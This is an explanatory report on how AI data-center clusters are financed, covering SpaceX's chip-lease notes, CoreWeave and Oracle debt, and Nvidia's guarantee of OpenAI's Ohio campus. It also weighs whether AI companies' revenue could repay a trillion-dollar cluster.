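Moody's rated the senior notes A3, and the rating agency KBRA rated them A-, the same level on its scale. Moody's rates SpaceX itself Baa1, one notch lower, and S&P rates it BBB. SpaceX is an unusual investment-grade borrower. S&P expects the company's spending to exceed its cash flow until 2030 and its borrowing to reach $132 billion in 2028, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX's Quickfire Investment Brings Skeptics* (2026).

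The lease terms explain much of the better rating. SpaceX must pay rent even if the chips fail or a natural disaster destroys them, so the noteholders do not depend on the equipment working. Investors get their principal back in under four years, well before the final maturity date, which leaves less debt outstanding as the chips lose value. The lenders also have a claim on the chips.

Together these protections add only one notch to the credit rating. Moody's gave the subordinated notes a preliminary Baa1, the same as SpaceX's own rating, and they yield only a tenth of a percentage point more than the senior notes, which mature later. Buyers apparently think repayment of both depends mainly on SpaceX paying its rent.

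If the rent stopped, the lenders would be left with several hundred thousand used chips and a legal claim against SpaceX. The $44 billion debt covers 93% of the chips' purchase price, so the lenders start with a cushion of only 7%. New chips have recently offered about 32% more computing power per dollar each year. If a used chip is worth only what the same computing power costs new, the $47.3 billion of hardware would be worth about $36 billion after one year and $27 billion after two. If SpaceX repaid the debt evenly over four years, it would owe $33 billion and then $22 billion. The chips would cover that debt only if the lenders could sell them at close to those values. After one year, a discount of more than 8% would leave the lenders with a loss.

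A discount that size is likely in a forced sale. No one has sold so many used AI chips at once, and SpaceX would be most likely to default if demand for AI computing had fallen, which would also lower the price of its chips. The chips would be in data centers that SpaceX mostly owns and runs, so the lenders would need access to those buildings or to others with enough power. Some lenders tried to stop SpaceX from launching the chips into orbit, where Elon Musk wants to build data centers, according to UA.News' *SpaceX creditors sought to ban launching pledged chips into space*. SpaceX says it will use the chips on Earth. It is unclear whether the final contract includes the ban.

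Investors demanded a higher yield because of these uncertainties. The longer senior notes yielded 8.259% on a day when American investment-grade bonds averaged 5.95%. On $25.2 billion, that difference adds $580 million a year in interest until repayments begin. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights said that buyers wanted a higher yield partly because they had lost money on SpaceX's earlier unsecured bonds. Demand was strong at that yield, though, and investors had committed to more than $19 billion before the sale, including $4 billion from the bond manager Pimco.

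The main benefit for SpaceX is that the SPV owes the debt, which helps protect SpaceX's credit rating. The benefit may be short-lived, since a KBRA representative said SpaceX would have to record the lease liabilities once the leases begin. The company had experience with this structure. In October 2025 xAI planned a $20 billion SPV for the chips at Colossus 2, with about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk's xAI to raise $20 billion using special Nvidia-backed structure*. Equity made up more than a third of that deal, a much larger share than Saturn's lenders accepted.

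### Weaker borrowers

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, pays very different interest rates depending on what its lenders can claim. It usually puts a batch of chips and the customer contract for them into an SPV, which then borrows. One such loan, for $8.5 billion, is investment grade. *The Continuity Stack* (Perera, 2026) argues that besides the chips, lenders rely on customers' payments, control over the cash, the power supply and access to the site, so that another operator could keep the computers earning if CoreWeave failed. In December 2026 CoreWeave was arranging another loan, for $4.3 billion, secured on chips and a contract with Meta, and had far more offers than it needed.

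CoreWeave's ordinary bonds have no such security. On December 1, its 9.75% bonds due in 2031 yielded 16.57%, twice as much as the Saturn notes. That yield implies a price of roughly 80 cents on the dollar. Holders of these bonds are paid from what is left after the SPVs' lenders are paid, so every new secured loan weakens the bondholders' position.

The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default also reflects this risk. In late July it reached about 8.55% of the insured debt a year, which implies a roughly 50% chance of default within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

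Oracle is a much larger company with a similar problem. In July 2026, S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, because of its spending on data centers. Another cut would make its bonds junk, and many of the insurers and pension funds that hold them could not easily buy more. Oracle's rating also affects other companies' debt, because Oracle is the tenant on several campuses. KBRA gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan campus that Oracle is leasing. It expects the rent to be 1.14 times the payments due on the notes, so a 13% shortfall in rent would leave the owner unable to pay.

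Banks have already had trouble selling debt of this type. JPMorgan and other banks lent $38 billion for Stargate campuses in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle leases, planning to sell the loans to investors. After more than six months, they still had not found enough buyers at the original price. Kimani reports that investors were reluctant to hold so much debt that depended on one tenant, and the banks eventually sold it at a discount.

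Blue Owl, the lender for Oracle's New Mexico project, faces a different risk. After failing to get permits for a planned gas plant, Oracle sent Blue Owl a force majeure notice, claiming that events outside its control excuse it from its obligations. In the Saturn lease, SpaceX gave up the right to make that kind of claim.

### Could investors fund a trillion-dollar cluster?

Builders could probably raise $1 trillion, but not easily for one company. That is a tenth of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate and about 13% of the total in Reuters' table. If builders spent it over six years, as in Ohio, and borrowed 60% of it, they would need about $100 billion of new debt a year. The bond market is large enough for that, since American companies issued over $2 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the past year.

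No hyperscaler could comfortably pay for the cluster from its own cash. According to the forecasts in Reuters' table, the average one will bring in about $1.1 trillion over five years, and the cluster would take nearly all of it.

The first obstacle to borrowing $600 billion for one tenant would be investors' limits on how much they will lend to a single company. Beignet's $27 billion was the largest investment-grade corporate bond sale in American history, and the cluster would need 22 sales of that size, or 150 commitments the size of Pimco's. Borrowing $100 billion a year would equal more than a fifth of all the investment-grade AI debt that JPMorgan expects in 2027. News of the banks' difficulties with the Stargate loans came in January 2026, six months before S&P cut Oracle's rating, which suggests that lenders reach this limit before a tenant's credit rating becomes a constraint.

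SpaceX got around these limits by paying more, so they are not absolute. Interest on $600 billion would be about $39 billion a year at Beignet's rate, about $50 billion at Saturn's, and almost $100 billion at the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. A strong tenant could pay the first two rates if its AI revenue grew as planned, so interest cost would probably be the last of the three limits to stop the project.

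An AI developer without a strong credit rating needs a stronger company to promise to pay if it can't. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing as long as such companies exist. Its evidence includes about $15.2 billion of loans that five companies issued to build 1.43 GW of data centers for Anthropic. Google has agreed to help if the tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, stops paying rent. The loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about the cost of a data center without its computers.

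At the same rate, the buildings for a 26 GW cluster would need about $275 billion of loans, and the chips would need far more. A company that guaranteed those loans could owe hundreds of billions of dollars on one project, and rating agencies would probably treat much of the guarantee as the company's own debt. The Ohio campus will test how far this kind of financing can go, because lenders for both SB Energy's buildings and OpenAI's chips there have to trust Nvidia's guarantees and a tenant without a strong credit rating.

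## Why do chip makers finance their own customers?

Chip makers finance their customers because it lets those with weak credit buy more chips, and because they can attach conditions that keep rivals' chips out. In this arrangement, called vendor financing, the seller may lend a customer money, buy its shares, guarantee its debts or rent, or promise to rent some of the capacity it builds. For example, Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of losses on buildings it will not own, so that OpenAI can rent them and fill them with Nvidia's chips. If the customers it finances fail, a chip maker loses money as well as sales.

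### Why a seller takes risks that a bank would refuse

A chip maker can accept a much higher risk of losing a whole loan than a bank can, because a bank earns only a few dollars of interest a year on each $100 it lends. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, chips that sell for $100 cost about $25 to make. If Nvidia lent a customer the full price, it would profit on average as long as the chance of repayment was above one in four, even if the chips were worthless after a default.

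Financing a customer raises sales only if nobody else would have bought the chips. Otherwise, it just adds risk. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said she expected supply to fall short of demand until at least January 2028. Financing can therefore add little to Nvidia's total sales before then. It matters more for later years, when supply may have caught up. The first Ohio buildings open in 2028.

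A guarantee also makes borrowing cheaper for the buyer. Constantin (2026) explains in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that when Nvidia guarantees the lease, lenders to OpenAI's landlord can judge the debt partly by Nvidia's credit, which is much stronger than OpenAI's. At SB Energy's average cost, the 4.25 GW that Nvidia is backing in Ohio would cost about $84 billion to build, so each percentage point off the interest rate would save up to $840 million a year. The effect is similar to a chip discount that only weak borrowers receive, while Amazon and Microsoft still pay full price.

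Chip makers' longest-lasting motive is probably to keep customers away from other chips. Several hyperscalers, which are Nvidia's largest customers, design their own chips, but most neoclouds don't. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, called neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on large cloud companies that won't turn to custom chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data-center sales to neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion. Sales to hyperscalers rose 71% to $60.1 billion, Tom's Hardware reported.

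### The Ohio guarantee

In late July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was discussing guarantees of about $250 billion for OpenAI's campus in Pike County. By August 14 the figure had fallen below $120 billion, and on August 17 the companies signed at $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the reduction came from covering less of the campus. The July figure was for the whole site, with 8 GW of computers, at about $31 billion per gigawatt. The signed deal covers 4.25 GW in nine buildings, at about $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia can choose to back the other 3.75 GW, which on the same terms would bring its total close to $200 billion.

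In return, Nvidia will be the campus's only supplier of AI computing equipment, with some limited exceptions (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia expects each generation of its systems there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, according to *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, its post making the case for the deal. At the 72% to 73% gross margins it forecasts for the year to January 2028, gross profit would be $108 billion to $146 billion per generation. The profit on one generation could cover the whole guarantee, and OpenAI's 20-year lease leaves time for several.

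Nvidia paid SB Energy $1.5 billion in advance for shares that it will receive later. If SB Energy sells shares to the public, Nvidia will get its shares at 90% of the offer price, so its $1.5 billion would buy about $1.67 billion worth. Nvidia has agreed to buy about $1.5 billion more at the full price, but only if SB Energy raises at least that much by selling new shares. That agreement expires in May 2027, according to Perera (2026).

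Nvidia's guarantee for each building takes effect only when the building is complete, ready for service and on lease to OpenAI. Before that, OpenAI owes no rent on it, so Nvidia has no missed payment to cover. If construction stops halfway, SB Energy and its lenders bear the loss. None of the Ohio guarantees should start before 2028. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reported that Nvidia had made no payments on any of its guarantees by November 17, 2026.

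If OpenAI's affiliate stopped paying rent on a finished building, several things would have to happen before Nvidia owed its main payment (Perera and Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*).

1. SB Energy sends the tenant a default notice and sends Nvidia a copy.
2. The tenant has a period in which to pay. Nvidia then has a period of its own in which it may pay the rent and keep the lease alive, but it doesn't have to. The public versions of the contracts black out how long these periods last.
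3. If nobody pays, Nvidia checks the claim and can choose what happens next. It can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end.
4. SB Energy recovers what it can from a new tenant or a buyer. Nvidia pays the difference between that amount and a minimum value set in the guarantee.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

If a building's minimum value were $10 billion, for example, and it sold for $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the $3 billion difference. OpenAI's promise to repay would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

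News reports disagreed about what Nvidia's guarantee covers. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* said it covers lease payments, while Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, said it covers the buildings' value and not the rent. Dina is closer to the main mechanism, but Nvidia's own post also mentions defined portions of the lease and power payments. Nvidia is not responsible for all the rent. At the average rate in SB Energy's contracts, the nine buildings would bring in about $208 billion over 20 years, roughly twice the guarantee's $105 billion cap.

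Nvidia's maximum exposure grows as buildings open, peaks at $105 billion, and shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. The guarantees can also end early, for instance if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

A lender to a later owner of one of these buildings might not be able to rely on Nvidia for payment. Under one clause, SB Energy can sell a building with its lease and keep the right to any payment Nvidia later owes, provided the buyer gives up its claim in writing. If OpenAI then defaulted, the buyer would have an empty building and SB Energy would receive Nvidia's payment. Perera found no sign that anyone has used the clause.

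The deal gives Nvidia considerable influence over a site that SB Energy owns and OpenAI operates. Nvidia can keep other companies' chips out while the exclusivity lasts, and after a default it could take over the lease or have SB Energy look for a new tenant. It would also own shares in SB Energy. But none of the published terms give it a say over which models OpenAI trains there, or for whom.

### Shares, warrants and promises to rent

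Nvidia earlier planned to finance OpenAI with cash. In September 2025 the two companies announced a partnership for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems went into service. Nvidia (2025) listed the partnership among the highlights of its November results, but Fortune reported in December that the companies had still not signed a final agreement. By August 2026 Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in all frontier developers combined, so it cannot have invested the full $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments had still grown to about 12 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia got the larger order for much less cash than planned, although it also took on the Ohio guarantee.

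Chip makers usually support neoclouds by promising to rent capacity from them. Lenders normally want a long contract with one strong customer before they finance a data center, while a neocloud may prefer to rent to many smaller ones. Nvidia agrees to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and the lender can count on that income. In exchange, Nvidia takes a share of the rent above that minimum, which gives it some of the income of a cloud company without having to own a cloud. Suppose a site could earn $1 billion a year and Nvidia guaranteed $400 million. If the neocloud earned $900 million, Nvidia would owe nothing and would receive a share of the $500 million above the minimum. Kress told analysts in August that Nvidia would "get paid twice", for the chips and then from the rent.

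Nvidia has an older arrangement of this sort with CoreWeave. It owns shares in the company and has agreed to buy its unsold computing capacity until April 2032, starting with an order worth $6.3 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, uses its own shares to finance a customer. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million shares at one cent each, roughly a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to 6 GW of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The warrant is in effect a rebate paid by AMD's other shareholders, whose stakes shrink. If OpenAI failed, AMD would lose a customer,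 but the warrant would not leave it owing anyone money.

Google's guarantees of Fluidstack's leases for Anthropic are closer to Nvidia's. The sites will use Google's TPUs, so Google is helping to create demand for its own chips. The loans involved come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, less than half of Nvidia's cap per gigawatt in Ohio. For a site in New York, Google backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations in 2025 and received warrants for about 14% of the landlord, TeraWulf, in return. In Ohio, by contrast, Nvidia gave its credit backing and also invested cash in the landlord. Google probably got better terms because TeraWulf was a small bitcoin miner that badly needed a financially strong company to back its tenant.

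### The charge of circular financing

Critics say Nvidia's own money pays for some of its sales. Nvidia invests in a developer or a neocloud, which uses the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records the sale, its share price rises, and it can afford to invest more. Reports of the Ohio talks revived the complaint in July, and Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% that morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). The investor Michael Burry, who had bet on Nvidia's shares falling, said of the deal, "around and around we go".

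Critics compare chip makers' financing of their customers to the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young phone and internet companies that were building networks faster than customer demand was growing. By 2000, Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customer financing, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. One borrower, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it more. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could report higher sales. As its borrowers failed, Lucent lost customers as well as the money it had lent them.

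Nvidia replies that the demand is real. In its post, it denies that the Ohio deal is circular, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease." Kress argued in August that developers are growing faster than their credit histories, that every cloud renting out Nvidia's chips is using them fully, that outside lenders judge each project for themselves, and that Nvidia could move the capacity to other customers if one failed. She also said that Nvidia was "not making loans".

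That last claim is accurate for the guarantees, but a guarantor still takes on similar risk to a lender, because it loses money in the same circumstances, only later. Nvidia also gives some customers more time to pay, which is a kind of short-term loan, although it describes those customers as investment-grade. Customers owed Nvidia $81 billion on October 25.

Nvidia's chances of finding new customers for the capacity would depend on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI had lost its users to Anthropic or Google, another company might well want a finished campus with power. If spending on AI had fallen everywhere, the buildings would be as hard to resell as SpaceX's leased chips, and Nvidia would have to pay just when its chip sales were dropping. Telecom equipment makers faced this kind of general fall because their borrowers all depended on the same boom.

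### How large is the exposure?

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. The table compares its commitments with that revenue. The amounts for guarantees and neoclouds come from Observer, and the amount for planned investments comes from Perera.

| Commitment, October 2026 | Maximum | Share of one quarter's revenue | When Nvidia pays |
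|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio campus guarantees | $105 billion | 91% | OpenAI defaults on a finished building |
| Credit support for power and computer systems | $9.5 billion | 8% | The partner defaults |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' building leases | $3.5 billion | 3% | The neocloud defaults |
| Neocloud commitments | $32 billion | 28% | The capacity is running and other terms are met |
| Planned investments, mostly in shares | $23 billion | 20% | On schedule, subject to conditions, with no default needed |
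| Total | $173 billion | 149% | |

The total is about eight months of Nvidia's net income. Nvidia could survive paying all of it, and it would never owe the full amount at once. The Ohio guarantees won't peak until all nine buildings are open, around 2030, and some of the neocloud commitments will have ended by then. Resale would also reduce the bill. If SB Energy recovered half of the guaranteed value in Ohio, Nvidia would owe about $52 billion, less than it earned in the October quarter.

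Lucent's position was much weaker than Nvidia's. Nvidia's guarantees and neocloud commitments total $150 billion, over a third of the roughly $420 billion in revenue it should earn this fiscal year. Lucent's commitments were only a quarter of its revenue, but its profit in 2000 was little more than $1 billion, so they equaled about seven years of profit, compared with about seven months for Nvidia.

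The argument that Nvidia's cash pays for its own sales is weak at the current scale. Even if frontier developers had spent all of Nvidia's nearly $50 billion on its chips in one year, that would account for about an eighth of the year's revenue. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) gives a higher estimate of $101 billion for Nvidia's stakes in AI startups and neoclouds, which may include gains in their value. He adds other commitments for a total of $581 billion, but nearly half of that is orders Nvidia has placed with its suppliers, which do not finance customers.

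The critics have a stronger case about sales that depend on Nvidia's credit. Kress expected developers that need support from Nvidia's balance sheet to make up about a quarter of its business in the following year, or around $180 billion of sales based on its August growth forecast. OpenAI alone might spend about $600 billion on Nvidia systems through 2030 if Nvidia backs the rest of the Ohio campus. That averages well over $100 billion a year, so losing OpenAI as a customer would reduce Nvidia's annual revenue by more than the full amount of the Ohio guarantee.

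Nvidia's largest commitments are to its suppliers. It has promised to buy $390 billion of memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It would owe much of that even if customers canceled their orders. In a general downturn, these commitments would be a bigger problem than the guarantees and would come due sooner, since $203 billion is due in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028.

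### A more careful Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the main advocate of these deals, resigned as chief executive on November 11, 2026, according to Mynavi News. The resignation followed a scandal over his private life. Kress, the chief financial officer, also became interim chief executive. On November 17, in her first results call in that role, she said Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support" for neoclouds.

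She also said that Nvidia's commitment begins only after a neocloud has found its own financing and its capacity is running and accepted by Nvidia. If the neocloud is late, Nvidia can reduce or cancel the commitment. Kress wants customers without investment-grade ratings to show that they have buyers for their computing capacity, according to NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'*. Her priority for new help is land, power and buildings, the same things Nvidia is backing in Ohio.

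It is unclear how much of this was new. Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* described a pause in new revenue-sharing deals, according to Observer. Kress said the disclosure did not mark a change in how Nvidia treats neoclouds and only made existing terms clearer, according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the old contracts stand and Nvidia signs fewer new ones. The published amounts can't show whether Nvidia's practice changed, because they date from October 25, before Huang left. Over the quarter, neocloud commitments had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion, but Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion.

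Investors were also unsure. CoreWeave's shares rose about 9% overnight after the call but were down more than 4% in regular trading the next day, according to *Warum CoreWeave, IREN und Nebius nach NVIDIAs Finanzierungs-Entwarnung wieder absacken*. Nvidia's conditions leave lenders exposed to delay, the main risk during construction. A lender may finance a neocloud's data center because Nvidia has promised to rent part of it, but if a late transformer or permit delays the opening, Nvidia can withdraw while the neocloud still owes the debt.

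## Could AI revenue repay a trillion-dollar cluster?

AI revenue in late 2026 could not repay a trillion-dollar cluster. The chips, buildings, interest and electricity would cost about $200 billion a year, before staff or research. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $131 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, and both reported operating losses. A developer that spent the same share of its revenue on computing as Anthropic does would need about $350 billion in annual revenue to pay for the cluster. If Anthropic keeps adding revenue at its October pace, it will reach that level in early 2029.

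### The yearly cost

A company that borrows to build a cluster has to repay the loan before its purchases go out of date. With equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, each payment is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where P is the amount borrowed, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 8% over five years, the company pays about 25 cents a year for each dollar borrowed. Over 15 years, it pays under 12 cents a year.

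For a rough estimate, suppose 65% of a trillion dollars buys equipment that lasts five years and 35% pays for buildings and power supply that last 15. At 8%, the payments are $163 billion a year for the equipment and $41 billion for the buildings and power supply. Using 20 GW of power all year at $60 per megawatt-hour adds $10.5 billion, for a total of about $214 billion a year.

Published figures give a similar total. At the prices Lee and Greenbaum use, chips and servers take 60% of the money, buildings 33% and power plants 7%. They estimate that AI chips last four to six years, buildings about 20 and power plants 25 or more. Financing costs about 8.3% for SpaceX's leased chips and about 6.6% for Meta's Louisiana campus. With those inputs, the cluster has about 22 GW of IT capacity, draws 27 GW including cooling, and costs $201 billion a year. Equipment accounts for $151 billion, buildings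 and power plants $36 billion and electricity $14 billion.

| Equipment life | Rough assumptions | Published inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $304 billion | $283 billion |
| 5 years | $214 billion | $201 billion |
| 7 years | $176 billion | $166 billion |

Both columns assume a $60 electricity price. This slightly overstates the cost in the second column, where the budget already includes the power plants, but even doubling the price would add only $14 billion. The interest rate matters only slightly more. At the 9% yearly return on cost that Reuters assumed for data centers, the total is $211 billion. Shortening the equipment's life from five years to three adds $82 billion.

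All these totals leave out repairs, taxes and the developer's other expenses. They also leave out the cost of the other chips the owner would need to run models for paying customers if the cluster only trained them. If the owner used part of the cluster to run models for customers, that part would start earning at once, but less of the cluster would be available for training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

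AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue extended to a full year. OpenAI's combines active subscriptions with recent usage projected over a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI would not explain its calculation to Forlini for *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026). She notes that leaked figures for AI startups often don't follow standard accounting rules.

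| Company | Measure | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Stock-market filing, full-year accounts |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | Stock-market filing, quarterly figure |
| Anthropic | Run rate, October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | Stock-market filing, company's own measure |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 billion | Unnamed source |
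| OpenAI | Run rate, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Presumably only the first row has been audited. US rules require audited full-year accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for later quarters, and a run rate is not an accounting figure. The two companies also count revenue differently, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so their combined total is only approximate.

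In September, Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The later reports put it at about $50 billion both at the end of September and at the end of November, when it was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. The $70 billion may have been a projection. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in October OpenAI was telling investors it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

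Neither company has nearly enough money left over for a cluster. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The expenses included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. Four such quarters would cover a twentieth of the cluster's yearly cost. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). At that pace, the two companies together spend about $154 billion a year on everything, including employees, research and computing, which is less than a trillion-dollar cluster would cost a year.

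Anthropic's accounts show how much revenue a developer might need. Its computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which makes the total about $19 billion. Nearly $9 billion of that fell in the first half, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That leaves about $10 billion for the third quarter, or 58% of that quarter's revenue. If a cluster costing $201 billion a year took up the same share, annual revenue would have to be about $350 billion. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, and at that pace it would take another 27 months to reach that level.

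Investors are already counting on revenue of this size. PitchBook (2026) calculated in June that a valuation of $965 billion required Anthropic to have revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. In November the company sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts expect 2030 to be the first full year in which Anthropic brings in more cash than it spends.

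The $350 billion also assumes that the cluster replaces the developer's other computing. Anthropic has already committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months. The total is close to the price of a trillion-dollar cluster, but spread over many sites and years. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, its money would last about three years without new investment.

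The hyperscalers have much more money, but their AI revenue is harder to measure because their audited annual accounts generally don't list it separately. J.P. Morgan Asset Management describes many of them as earning from AI indirectly, through higher demand for cloud services. Part of that demand comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding hyperscalers' AI sales to the developers' revenue would count some of the same money twice. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan expected hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027. The cluster's yearly cost would be less than a quarter of that. But most of this cash comes from advertising, retail and ordinary software, so using it would mean subsidizing the cluster from other businesses.

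### How long chips keep their value

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. In Lee and Greenbaum's example, a $50,000 chip costs $10,000 a year in the accounts if its expected life is five years, and $12,500 if it is four. The company pays the same cash either way, but the longer life makes its yearly profit look higher.

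Companies mostly depreciate their servers over four to six years, but they disagree even about similar equipment. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who had bet against Nvidia, argued that chips last only two to three years. He estimated that hyperscalers would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

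The critics' case is mainly about competition from newer chips, which Nvidia releases every year. If the rent on an old chip falls as fast as the price of new computing power has been falling, about 24% a year, the chip would earn 43% of its original rent after three years and 25% after five. The owner would have to earn most of the money early, so equal yearly payments don't suit that pattern. At that rate of decline, a trillion-dollar cluster whose chips last five years would need to bring in about $284 billion in its first year to break even. That is almost the same as the yearly cost with a three-year life, so the two sides can agree about how long chips last and still disagree about whether the cluster is profitable.

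The cost of electricity is rarely the reason to retire a chip. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a Rubin GPU uses about $1,900 of electricity a year including cooling, compared with a purchase price of $80,500. But an owner who can't get a larger grid connection might replace chips early, while they still cover their running costs. Computing power per watt has improved by about a third each year, so an owner who replaced chips after five years could fit about four times as much computing into the same power supply.

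Rental prices in 2026 support the longer useful lives. Lee and Greenbaum found in May that rents for the A100, from 2020, and the H100, from 2022, were still high enough to imply useful lives of five to six years or more. They suggest that owners can move older chips to less demanding work, such as some inference or generating training data, but allow that the high rents might only reflect a shortage. Anthropic's results also suggest a shortage, since it blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on short-term computing that cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts.

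Rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what a chip will earn once the shortage ends. A trillion-dollar cluster might help end the shortage, because its chips would add several times the computing power that all AI companies had in 2025. Five years is a reasonable assumption for an owner that keeps the chips busy with its own models, but three years is safer for a lender, who would have to sell or rent them out after a default, probably when demand was weak.

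### How much revenue the industry needs

Most published estimates cover the whole industry. In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated an estimate from its parent bank's research that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion in yearly revenue, or $35 a month from every iPhone user.

The $650 billion estimate looks low if chips last about five years. Some forecasts put the whole build-out at over $5 trillion, so $650 billion a year would be about 13 cents per dollar invested. The trillion-dollar cluster must earn 20 cents per dollar each year just to cover its costs. At that rate, $650 billion a year would support about $3.2 trillion of investment.

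In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, the world spends $7.6 trillion on AI between 2026 and 2031, about $6 trillion of it by the end of 2030. If the equipment must bring in 20 cents of revenue a year for each dollar spent, that $6 trillion would require $1.2 trillion a year. Citi (2025) forecast that AI revenue would grow by nearly 80% a year, from $43 billion in 2025 to $780 billion in 2030, which is about two-thirds of the revenue required.

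AI revenue is so far running ahead of Citi's forecast, whose growth rate implies about $77 billion for 2026. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months, and OpenAI took in about $17 billion in the second and third quarters. If both companies match their latest run rates in the fourth quarter, they will add about $33 billion. That would bring the total to $83 billion, not counting OpenAI's first quarter or any other company's sales. Even if the industry's revenue reached $780 billion, a single trillion-dollar cluster would use up a quarter of it.

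### The case that revenue will be large enough

Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that each tenfold increase in spending had so far produced the revenue to justify it. He calculated in 2024 that OpenAI's revenue run rate was doubling about every six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Extending that trend to the end of October 2026 gives about $81 billion, which was Anthropic's run rate on that date. OpenAI's was about $50 billion.

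He also asked what it would take for one large technology company to earn $100 billion a year from AI. If a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought a $100-a-month AI add-on, the revenue would be $140 billion a year. ChatGPT already has nearly that many paying users, about 100 million, but they pay much less than $100 a month. Dividing all of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue among them, including what businesses paid, gives only $33 a month each.

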